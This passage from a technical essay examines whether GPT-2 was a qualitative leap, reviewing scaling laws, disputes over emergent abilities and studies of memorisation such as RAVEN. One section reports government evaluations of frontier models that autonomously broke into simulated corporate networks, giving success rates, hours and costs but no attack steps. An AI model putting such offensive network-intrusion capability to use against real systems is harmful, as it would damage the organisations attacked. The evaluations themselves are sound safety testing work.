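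Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using ten times the computation to train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, varying size and data separately, and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the computation. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It used the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the data. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%.

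So a smaller model can beat a larger one of similar design with the same training compute, and parameter count alone is a poor measure of scale. Chinchilla's ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, or about 30 billion tokens for GPT-2. WebText has about 10 billion, at roughly four characters per token. OpenAI did not report how many times the models went through it, but if all four saw the same amount of text, GPT-2, the largest, fell furthest below that ratio. That could explain part of its shortfall against the forecasts.

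### How well loss predicts task results

Scaling laws describe a model's loss, but most people care about what the model can do, and the two don't always improve together. From the second-largest GPT-2 model to the largest, perplexity on WikiText-103 fell by 21%, but accuracy on common nouns did not rise. This can happen because loss averages over every word in a text, while a task may depend on very few of them.

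The gap was more noticeable with GPT-3. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay in favour of scaling, called GPT-3 a "qualitative leap" and found it odd that standard benchmarks largely missed it. Nothing in the scores on Penn Treebank or LAMBADA, the essay argued, would have led anyone to expect such funny and creative writing. GPT-3's results at learning tasks from a few examples might have, but only for readers who already thought that ability important. Yet the loss had fallen almost exactly as forecast. Predicting the loss was evidently much easier than predicting which abilities would come with it. (Whether such abilities appear suddenly is a separate dispute, about emergent abilities.)

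In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing results to measure how often forecasts for particular tasks work. They found predictable, close-to-linear improvement in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. OpenAI's claim of log-linear gains "across tasks" therefore needs checking for each task, and four noisy data points per task are rarely enough.

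In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), nonetheless made a strong case for loss as the main measure of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argued that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text. Pachocki published the log perplexity on held-out code of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured before any later training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, noted that this measures prediction rather than success at tasks, but was struck by how closely it still tracks the models' apparent usefulness.

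The same data contain a large exception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concluded that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. One of these stages is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports figures that Anthropic, a rival laboratory, used to make this point. The last column shows Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

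| OpenAI model | Log perplexity before later training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 should be the strongest of these models based on loss alone, but o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after the first stage of training. Loss is less useful for judging the finished system.

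This exception does not affect comparisons among the four 2019 models, which had only the first stage of training, so lower loss among them is a fair sign of a generally better model. But it does affect any argument that uses GPT-2's smooth curve to predict what models in 2026 can do, because much of their ability came from training that GPT-2 never had.

### Size and better methods

Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, made the more surprising claim in the same post that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means anything that gets more ability out of the same computation, such as a better design or better data. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some then among the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train,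 which is less than outsiders had typically estimated. Kaplan added that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Laboratories need it for the experiments that lead to better methods, even if no single training run is enormous.

Estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) quotes a standard estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. Its own estimate for 2023 to 2025, which includes later stages of training, is 16- to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks to place models on one scale, estimates about sixfold a year.

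Language models have also improved through better data and model recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public model recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data had cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Their models were tiny by current standards, and the proportions may differ for large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. Gains from those methods cannot be divided neatly between method and scale, because they required both.

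The four GPT-2 models share the same design and data, so OpenAI could fairly credit the differences between them to size and the computation that came with it. But almost everything changed between GPT and GPT-2. At the older rate of threefold a year, improvements in methods over the eight months between them would be worth about a doubling of computation, while OpenAI increased the parameters more than tenfold. On that estimate, size contributed more than methods did, although WebText may have been worth far more than eight months of ordinary progress. Kaplan's statement is about recent years, so it does not overturn this, but it does rule out crediting size alone for the progress from GPT-2 to the systems of 2026.

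### From a trend to a jump

Premise 3 works best as a forecast. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes its author's earlier expectation that the curves would bend by about 100 billion parameters, which would have made further growth hard to justify. GPT-3 reached 175 billion with no noticeable bend. Someone who assumed in 2019 that the trend would continue would have predicted the next year better than many people who knew the field well.

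The amount of improvement was harder to predict. Extending GPT-2's straight line on LAMBADA to the size of GPT-3 gives a perplexity of about 0.6, which is impossible because a perfect predictor scores 1. A power law through the smallest and largest 2019 models gives 2.5. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported 3.0, so the power law was a reasonable guide over a hundredfold increase in size.

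Steady improvement with model size is not evidence that GPT-2 was different in kind. A trend predicts a new model well only if that model behaves much as the earlier ones suggest, so the better the forecast, the weaker the case that the latest model broke the pattern. Supporters of a jump can still argue that GPT-2 crossed a threshold of usefulness or had practical consequences, since steady improvement can lead to either.

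On WikiText-103, GPT-2's gain per doubling of model size was the same in the last step as in the first. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows what a break in a trend looks like, using two straight lines fitted to OpenAI's newly published figures. Log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. These figures show change over time rather than with model size, and they come from a small set of held-out code. Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the change in slope is a measurement artefact, but doubts it.

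Comparing the four models with each other cannot show whether the whole family jumped ahead of earlier models. If WebText or the design changes had made all four much better, their scores would still rise just as smoothly with size. But the jump would then appear in the 124-million-parameter model too, and GPT-2's size would not be the cause. OpenAI could have checked this by training a model of that size on GPT's collection of books and giving it the same tests, at a small fraction of GPT-2's cost.

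## Whether new abilities appear suddenly

Prediction error fell smoothly across OpenAI's four 2019 models, but that does not rule out abilities appearing suddenly. The error is an average over every word, so a model could go from getting every sum wrong to getting every sum right while its average error hardly changed. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities really do appear suddenly, mostly using models much larger than GPT-2.

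### The definition of an emergent ability

The usual definition of an emergent ability comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Under this definition, an emergent ability is one that larger models have but that is "not present in smaller models". Scores stay near the level of random guessing until models reach some threshold size, then rise well above that level. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

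One of their examples is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that many researchers wrote together. The arithmetic test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. With two worked examples in the prompt, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, even as training computation grew by several factors of ten. The score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, and in LaMDA, a family of Google models, the same rise came at 68 billion.

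| Ability | Model family | Size at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU, 57 topics) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

These sizes depend on how a developer built and trained the model, so arithmetic does not emerge at one fixed size. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was close to guessing. In LaMDA models fine-tuned to write out their working, doing so began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters.

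### How scoring can create a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps may come from how researchers score the tests. An arithmetic test usually gives a point for a completely correct answer and nothing for an answer with one wrong digit. If a task has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, its chance of getting the whole task right is p¹⁰.

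| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

In a ten-step task, increasing p, the chance of getting each step right, from 0.7 to 0.95 raises the average number of correct steps from 7 to 9.5. That is a moderate improvement, but the chance of getting the whole task right goes from about 3% to 60%. Someone who saw only the whole-task figures would think the ability had appeared from almost nothing.

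The formula also shows how a smooth fall in prediction error can produce such a curve. The logarithm of p¹⁰ is ten times the logarithm of p, so each doubling of the success rate takes the same improvement in the log probability of each step. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% takes as much improvement as going from 30% to 60%, but on an ordinary graph the first doubling looks like a flat line. A small test would probably miss it too, because a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

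Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scores with measures that give partial credit. Quanta Magazine reported that on addition problems, larger models then got steadily more of the digits right, and the jump disappeared. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage of sudden new abilities "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

Wei and colleagues had already noted part of this problem, warning that exact-match scoring could disguise small improvements that compound. They rechecked six emergent BIG-Bench tasks using the probability that models gave to the right answers, and found that it was already rising in small models whose scores still looked like chance. The two groups therefore agree on much of the data but disagree about whether an ability is "not present" in a model that is slowly getting better at it and still almost never succeeds.

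### Jumps that survive finer scoring

Compounding steps cannot explain every case, because some of Wei and colleagues' examples are multiple-choice tests with only one step. Accuracy on these is still all-or-nothing, since a model gets no credit until it ranks the right option first. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test, using two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so it penalises a confident wrong answer more than a hesitant one.

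Both measures, like accuracy, began to improve only when the model's prediction error on its training text fell below a certain level. The researchers proposed defining emergence by this error instead of by model size. Even if performance then rises gradually instead of jumping, the rise can't be forecast from the flat part of the curve before it.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, and this threshold exists whichever metric is used. This refutes the claim that emergence is always an artefact of the metric, but we can't infer from one specially designed problem how many everyday abilities have a similar threshold.

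Another reply is that the jump is real even if the arithmetic of p¹⁰ is right. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and an accountant has no use for a program that gets most of the digits right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the choice of metric also depends on what counts as mastering the task. This is a good argument that usefulness can jump, but it doesn't show that the jumps are unpredictable, because anyone who had measured p could have predicted them.

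### Luck between training runs

Both camps mostly relied on one training run for each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They did 200 runs at each size, changing only random choices such as the starting values of the parameters. At many sizes the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

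To see how this can mislead, suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and that 30% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next. The average score rises from about 31% to 56%. But a laboratory that trains only one model of each size has a 42% chance of seeing the score jump from 5% to 90%, and a 12% chance of seeing it fall from 90% to 5%.

The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used continuous measures, so it was not an artefact of scoring. They also found a real threshold at three layers, the smallest depth at which any run learned to add longer numbers. Models with a single layer never did, however wide they were. But most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so testing a single series of models would have put the threshold too high.

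Training a large model 80 times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers took a finished model with 0.5 billion parameters and scrambled its last attention layer and its output layer. They then retrained it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored roughly at the guessing level or better. A model three times as large consistently reached that level at 10%.

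A score below guessing means that the model did not give a valid answer. The runs differed mainly in their ability to respond in the multiple-choice format, and Zhao and colleagues think this ability also drives the jump on MMLU in ordinary models. What appears suddenly may therefore be much narrower than general knowledge. The error on the training text varied only slightly between runs and showed no split, so two models with nearly the same prediction error can differ completely on a particular task.

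### What the word should require

In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview of the field, still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Part of the difficulty is that a sharp curve alone is weak grounds for calling an ability "emergent". In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell use the term as complexity scientists do. In that field, emergence means that a system with many parts has a new higher-level property, which a much simpler description can capture. For example, a gas has too many molecules to track, but its temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict a great deal about it.

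By that standard, researchers claiming that addition emerged in a model would need evidence from inside the network that it had formed a compact procedure for adding, rather than a large store of remembered sums and rules of thumb. How quickly the score rose would matter much less.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) comes closer to evidence of this kind. It covers models from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. That range includes the two smallest GPT-2 sizes. Abilities appeared suddenly and at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for the task. But these jumps occurred within the training of a single model, and they do not by themselves produce a jump between a smaller finished model and a larger one.

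*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a claimed jump still appears when the metric, the prompt or the subset of questions changes, and whether a mechanism explains it. The prompt matters because a model may be working out the task from examples in it. Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, concluded that supposedly emergent abilities result from this in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language.

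### GPT-2's factual questions

The best candidate for an emergent ability in GPT-2 is answering factual questions. GPT-2 scored 4.1%, while the smallest 2019 model did not beat the trivial method's 1.0%. Wei and colleagues require an emergent ability to be present in larger models and absent from smaller ones. Read literally, that definition fits if "present" means doing better than the trivial method.

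But 1.0% is an odd threshold for deciding whether a model has the ability. The trivial method scores 1.0% by repeating popular answers, and a model can score less than that and still know some facts. The smallest model scored nearly 0.8%, and GPT-2 is about 3.6 doublings larger, so the two scores are consistent with a steady relative gain of about 58% per doubling. If the gain was steady, accuracy rose past 1.0% without any sudden change at that point.

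The scoring also required an answer to match a reference exactly. Suppose, as a simplification, that every answer is three tokens long and a model has the same chance of getting each token right. Raising that chance from 20% to 34.5% would then raise the score from 0.8% to 4.1%. Real questions vary more in difficulty. GPT-2's correct answers were concentrated among those it was most confident about, which suggests that it had learned some facts well and most not at all. Each fact may then have its own small threshold, and the total score would still rise gradually as larger models learned more facts.

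Either way, this was a small gain from a low baseline. Comparing the probability that each of the four models assigned to the correct answer for each question would be a better test than counting exact matches.

Wei and colleagues' wider list does not support the case for a jump at GPT-2. Every ability on it first appeared at 6 billion parameters or more, at least about four times GPT-2's size, except for eight-digit addition, which appeared at 40 million.

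### GPT-3 and learning from examples

Many people place the qualitative change at GPT-3 rather than GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern called the benefits of GPT-3's size "qualitatively distinct" from learning more facts and text. Gwern argued that GPT-2 had learned to do common tasks such as summarising, whereas GPT-3 had learned to pick up new tasks from instructions or a few examples in the prompt. GPT-3 could do sums, unscramble anagrams and complete analogies without further training.

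Gwern also suggested why abilities might appear suddenly. A small network can reduce its error by memorising some sums, but the web contains too many to memorise them all. With enough data and capacity, a general procedure for adding becomes a more efficient way to predict them, and training may switch to it quite abruptly. Learning from examples might arise in the same way, when the tasks are so many and varied that one general method works better than a separate trick for each. Gwern suspected that GPT-2 was too small for this, or that OpenAI had not trained it for long enough. The idea is plausible and fits some later work on small models, but in 2020 it was a conjecture about what went on inside GPT-3.

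The evidence from that time is mixed. The arithmetic results looked abrupt, but they were scored by exact match. Four- and five-digit sums also needed a larger model than three-digit sums, as one would expect if errors compound over more digits. GPT-3 beat systems trained specially for TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions, and this may be the more important result. But Wei and colleagues counted performance on TriviaQA among the abilities that improved smoothly and predictably with model size.

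Learning from examples also predates GPT-3, since OpenAI had put worked examples in GPT-2's prompts for translation and factual questions. GPT-3 was far better at it, and people began to use language models differently as a result. A strict test of Gwern's claim would have given GPT-2 and GPT-3 the same new tasks, with and without examples, and measured how much the examples helped each model.

GPT-3's failures were also a poor guide to what later models could do. Given a single example, it did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be GPT-3's design, which reads text in only one direction. PaLM later succeeded with the same kind of design and about three times as many parameters.

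### A simulated network in 2026

The same measurement problem affects much stronger systems. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a test of whether OpenAI's models could break into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 23 of their completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Britain's cyber security agency titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

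The models could certainly accomplish much more than before. It is harder to say whether their underlying ability jumped, because breaking into a network takes many steps and the headline result counts only complete successes. On a task with 32 steps, increasing the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing all of them from 3% to 72%.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, includes results on an easier network with 32 known steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all of them, in 3 of 10 attempts, so the ability appears new if only full completions count. Counting the steps completed shows a clear improvement on an existing ability, because Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and the next best model averaged 16.

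*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a finer comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular gave both models 226 challenges of varying difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). That is a very large rise for one generation of models, but the older model could already solve some of the challenges.

Success rates don't measure differences in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect scores, but Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 to break into the network, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

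Whether the result shows a jump in ability depends partly on how far GPT-5.6 Sol got and whether it was still making progress when its runs ended. If it was close to finishing, a modest improvement could have been enough for its successors to finish. If it stayed near the start however long it ran, the case for a jump would be much stronger. AISI planted no route into this network, so it has no ready-made list of steps to count and would have to choose milestones that any successful route must pass. Testing models of intermediate strength would also help, as would repeating the test without the setup error that gave all three models more access than AISI intended.

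AISI also observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen before in its simulated networks. This is a better candidate for a new kind of ability than the success rate. But AISI had deliberately built a weakness into its earlier networks, so models had less need to do their own research. The most useful comparison would be with what GPT-5.6 Sol tried on the same network before it failed.

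## Copying and novelty in generated text

Whether an ability appears suddenly or gradually matters little if the model is only repeating its training text. Premise 4 of the argument for a jump is that GPT-2 was doing more than that. For its prose, researchers could test this fairly directly, by searching WebText for the passages GPT-2 wrote. (Whether WebText contained answers to OpenAI's test questions is a separate problem.)

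### What counts as memorisation

Researchers usually check for copying by searching for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. "Four score and seven" is a 4-gram, and a 2-gram is also called a bigram. This method detects some forms of memorisation well and others poorly.

| Form | What the model does | Does a search for shared 8-grams find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | Repeats a training passage word for word | Yes, if the passage has at least eight words |
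| Near-copying | Repeats a passage with small changes or in paraphrase | Only where eight words in a row are unchanged |
| Template filling | Keeps a fixed frame and changes the names or numbers | Only if the frame has eight words in a row |
| Counterfactual memorisation | Predicts a passage well only because that passage was in its training data | No |

A copy of a page with every eighth word changed would share no 8-grams with the original, although seven eighths of its words would be the same.

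Counterfactual memorisation concerns a model's predictions instead of its output. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as the expected gain in a model's score on a text x from having x in the training data:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | S contains x] − E[M(A(S), x) | S does not contain x]

Here S is a random part of the full training set, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly. E is the average over many such parts and training runs. If models trained with a certain page predict 70% of its tokens correctly, and models trained without it predict 40%, the page scores 0.3.

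To estimate this, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three datasets. Each model had about 112 million parameters, nearly as many as the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 models, and trained on a random quarter of 2.1 million documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. Among the news pages, an announcement written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, a soup recipe 0.58 and a report about a suspended student in Texas 0.28. Formulaic notices about new stock options scored only 0.04. The data contained many similar notices with different company names, so a model could learn the template from the others. A low score can also mean that a text was too irregular for any model to learn.

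Training hundreds of large models is impractical, so *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a measure that needs less computation. Nobody has published counterfactual scores for GPT-2, so the evidence about it comes mostly from searches for copied text.

### Why a model can memorise and generalise

A model that generalises well should still memorise some things. Grammar alone can't complete "the capital of France is" with "Paris", so a model has to store the answer. Idioms, proverbs and famous speeches are similar, because the most likely continuation of a well-known line is the next line. Good prediction therefore requires reciting them, which doesn't stop the model from writing new sentences elsewhere.

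A match with the training text also doesn't prove that a model memorised it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model that can add, which will produce the correct sum whether or not that sum was in its training data. They also gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the models completed it exactly. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage. When the training set was large and free of duplicates, models completed training passages only about as often as unseen ones, so the remaining successes came from good prediction.

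For GPT-2, then, finding a single recited passage settles little. It matters much more how much of its ordinary writing is copied.

### OpenAI's three checks

Radford and colleagues made three observations about memorisation, and each rules out something different.

Most of GPT-2's continuations of held-out articles shared less than 1% of their 8-grams with the training text, and over 30% shared none. The median for the articles' real continuations was 2.6%. In a passage of 1,000 words, a single copied run of 17 words is enough to reach 1%. The low overlap shows that GPT-2 didn't usually write by joining long pieces of existing pages, but it doesn't rule out near-copying or template filling. An average over ordinary samples could easily miss a few passages that the model had memorised.

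GPT-2 could store a long passage word for word, at least if the passage had occurred many times in its training data. When Radford and colleagues gave it the first sentence and a half of the Gettysburg Address, which appears about 40 times in WebText, and always took the most probable next token, it reproduced the speech. When they sampled from the full vocabulary instead, GPT-2 copied for a while and then drifted into its own text in a similar style, typically within 100 to 200 tokens. Any one copy of the speech would probably score low on Zhang and colleagues' measure of counterfactual memorisation, since removing it would leave about 39 others. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a model can't reproduce the text.

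The third observation was that perplexity on the training text and on held-out text was similar for all four models, and that both improved as the models grew. A model that relied on stored pages would predict its training text much better than held-out text. For example, Zhang and colleagues' models, which went through their data 60 times, correctly predicted 44% of training tokens on one web dataset but only 28% of held-out tokens. GPT-2 had no such gap, so storing individual pages cannot explain its general skill at prediction.

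But perplexity is an average too. If GPT-2 had perfectly memorised one page in every thousand, or about 8,000 pages, its average loss on the training text would be only about 0.1% lower. Pages that occur in both the training and held-out text would also hide memorisation, because they improve both scores.

### RAVEN

The most thorough study of copying by GPT-2 came two years later, when McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) introduced a set of analyses called RAVEN in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* OpenAI gave them access to WebText, GPT-2's unreleased training data, so they could search it directly.

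GPT-2 was prompted with 1,000 held-out WebText passages of about 500 words each and continued each one for about 1,000 words, using top-k sampling with k = 40, as OpenAI had. The baseline was the human text that followed the same prompts. An n-gram counted as new if it occurred neither in the training data nor earlier in the same passage. The test also covered three smaller models trained on WikiText-103: an LSTM (an older type of network), a transformer and a variant called Transformer-XL.

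For short runs of words, all the models' text was less novel than human text. In the WikiText-103 test, 6% of the bigrams in human text were new, compared with 2 to 3% in the models' text. For three-word runs, the figures were 31% for human text and 17 to 22% for the models' text. The difference disappeared at around six words, and for longer runs the models' text was more novel than human text. GPT-2 followed the same pattern.

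OpenAI searched only for runs of eight words, a length at which language models' text looks more original than people's. A search for runs of two to five words would have given the opposite result. OpenAI's figure was correct, and eight words is a sensible length for detecting copied sentences, but the claim that GPT-2 copies less than people do is true only for longer runs.

One text can be less original than another in its parts but more original as a whole. McCoy and colleagues explain this with a training set that contains only one sentence, "alligators resemble crocodiles, and dolphins resemble sharks". Both "alligators resemble sharks" and "crocodiles resemble dolphins" would be new sentences, but the first contains only word pairs from the training set, while both pairs in the second are new. GPT-2's text was more like "alligators resemble sharks" than human text was.

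Part of GPT-2's shortage of new short phrases came from how the researchers sampled its text. Sampling from only the 40 most probable tokens removes many unusual combinations. McCoy and colleagues tried 12 sampling methods and found that anything that made the text more novel also lowered its quality, which they measured by how well another model could predict it. When they sampled from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities added up to 95%, GPT-2 came very close to human text on both measures. Its average duplication score was 4.41, compared with 4.47 for people (lower means more novel), and its perplexity under the other model was 93.7, compared with 89.4. The shortage is therefore weaker evidence about what GPT-2 had learned than it first appears.

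### New sentence structures

In RAVEN, McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the models were inserting new words into old sentence patterns. They used parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence, to compare the generated text with the training text.

| Share that is new | Human text | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of parts of speech in a sentence | 59% | 62% |
| Tree structure of a sentence | 61% | 64% |
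| Two particular words in a particular grammatical relation | 5% | 3% |
| A particular word in a particular grammatical role | 0.15% | 0.07% |

The researchers checked by hand the part-of-speech sequences that seemed new in GPT-2's text and found that the parsers had labelled only 76% of them correctly. The figure for human text was 77%, so the comparison between the two should still be roughly right.

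Nearly two thirds of GPT-2's sentences had a structure found nowhere in WebText. This is the best evidence against template filling, because a sentence that only swaps a name or a number in a stored template keeps the template's structure. It is weaker evidence against near-copying, because a paraphrase can change a sentence's grammar and keep its content.

GPT-2 also wrote words that do not occur in WebText, such as "IKEA-ness" and "Swissified", by combining familiar tokens. The researchers themselves judged that 96% of its new words were well formed and 94% fitted the grammar of their sentence, compared with 99% and 97% in human text. It formed 72 of 74 new plurals correctly. One was "LHAWs", from an abbreviation GPT-2 had seen only in the passage it was continuing, so it must have applied a general rule. The error "752th" is also evidence of a rule, because GPT-2 added the regular ending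 where English uses "752nd".

Claims of novelty like these require searching the training data, because intuition about what a large dataset contains is unreliable. McCoy and colleagues found the incorrect regular form of all 92 basic irregular English verbs in WebText, GPT-2's training data. Psychologists have long assumed that a child who says "becomed" or "teached" invented the form, but GPT-2 could have copied such a form.

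### Long copied passages

GPT-2 still occasionally copied long passages, and in several cases an entire generated passage of more than 1,000 words was in the training data. Much of this text was probably not useful prose. The example McCoy and colleagues printed consists of error messages from a payment form, a notice about a security company's trademark and a long series of blank lines. Copied passages of 100 words or more had occurred far more often in the training data than random passages of that length, and one had occurred 176,424 times. The held-out human text also contained a copied passage of this length.

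People who deliberately try to recover training text can find rarer material. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered passages from GPT-2, including some that had occurred only once in the training data. They identified about 600 passages, according to *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), but this is a minimum because they had to identify them by hand.

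In ordinary samples, GPT-2 did not copy more than the three smaller models, which suggests that copying does not explain its improvement over them. McCoy and colleagues found no consistent effect of size, and GPT-2 was the most original of the four. Later tests on other models did find an effect. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reports that the larger models in a family memorise two to five times as much as the smaller ones.

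### The choice of human text

The comparison with people also depends on which human text researchers use. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024), Merrill, Elazar and Smith repeated the n-gram test on Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a dataset about 30 times the size of WebText. They first compared Pythia's text with held-out text from the Pile, as McCoy and colleagues had done with WebText. But a quarter of the held-out documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4% were complete duplicates, so the researchers added a second baseline of Reddit posts and scientific texts written after the Pile was collected.

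| Share of runs that are new | Later human text | Pythia, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 5% | 8% |
| 10 tokens | 98% | 93% |
| 100 tokens | 100% | 99% |

Pythia's text was more original than human text in short runs and less original in long ones, the reverse of the RAVEN pattern. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger model and dataset may be the reason, but their results also point to two simpler causes, the sampling method and the choice of comparison text. They sampled from Pythia's full vocabulary, and when they restricted the choice of tokens, its short runs became less original than human text, as GPT-2's had been. When they compared Pythia's text with the Pile's held-out text, including duplicates, Pythia's looked more original at every length.

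WebText's held-out articles also contain some duplicated material, so OpenAI's median of 2.6% may overstate how much people repeat by chance. GPT-2 might not have looked more original than people, even in long runs, if it had been compared with articles written after 2017. The absolute figures are safer evidence than the comparison, because a sample that shares less than 1% of its 8-grams with WebText contains little verbatim copying regardless of how much people repeat.

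### How much GPT-2 could store

Another way to test the copying hypothesis is to ask how much text would fit into GPT-2's parameters. Morris and colleagues measured this with small models of GPT-2's design, which they trained on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored them. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and therefore carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information. The researchers enlarged the dataset until the amount stored stopped growing, which happened at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For GPT-2 this gives:

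1.542 billion parameters × 3.6 bits ≈ 5.6 billion bits ≈ 0.7 GB

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a plausible range of 2 to 4. That range would give GPT-2 a capacity of 0.4 to 0.8 GB.

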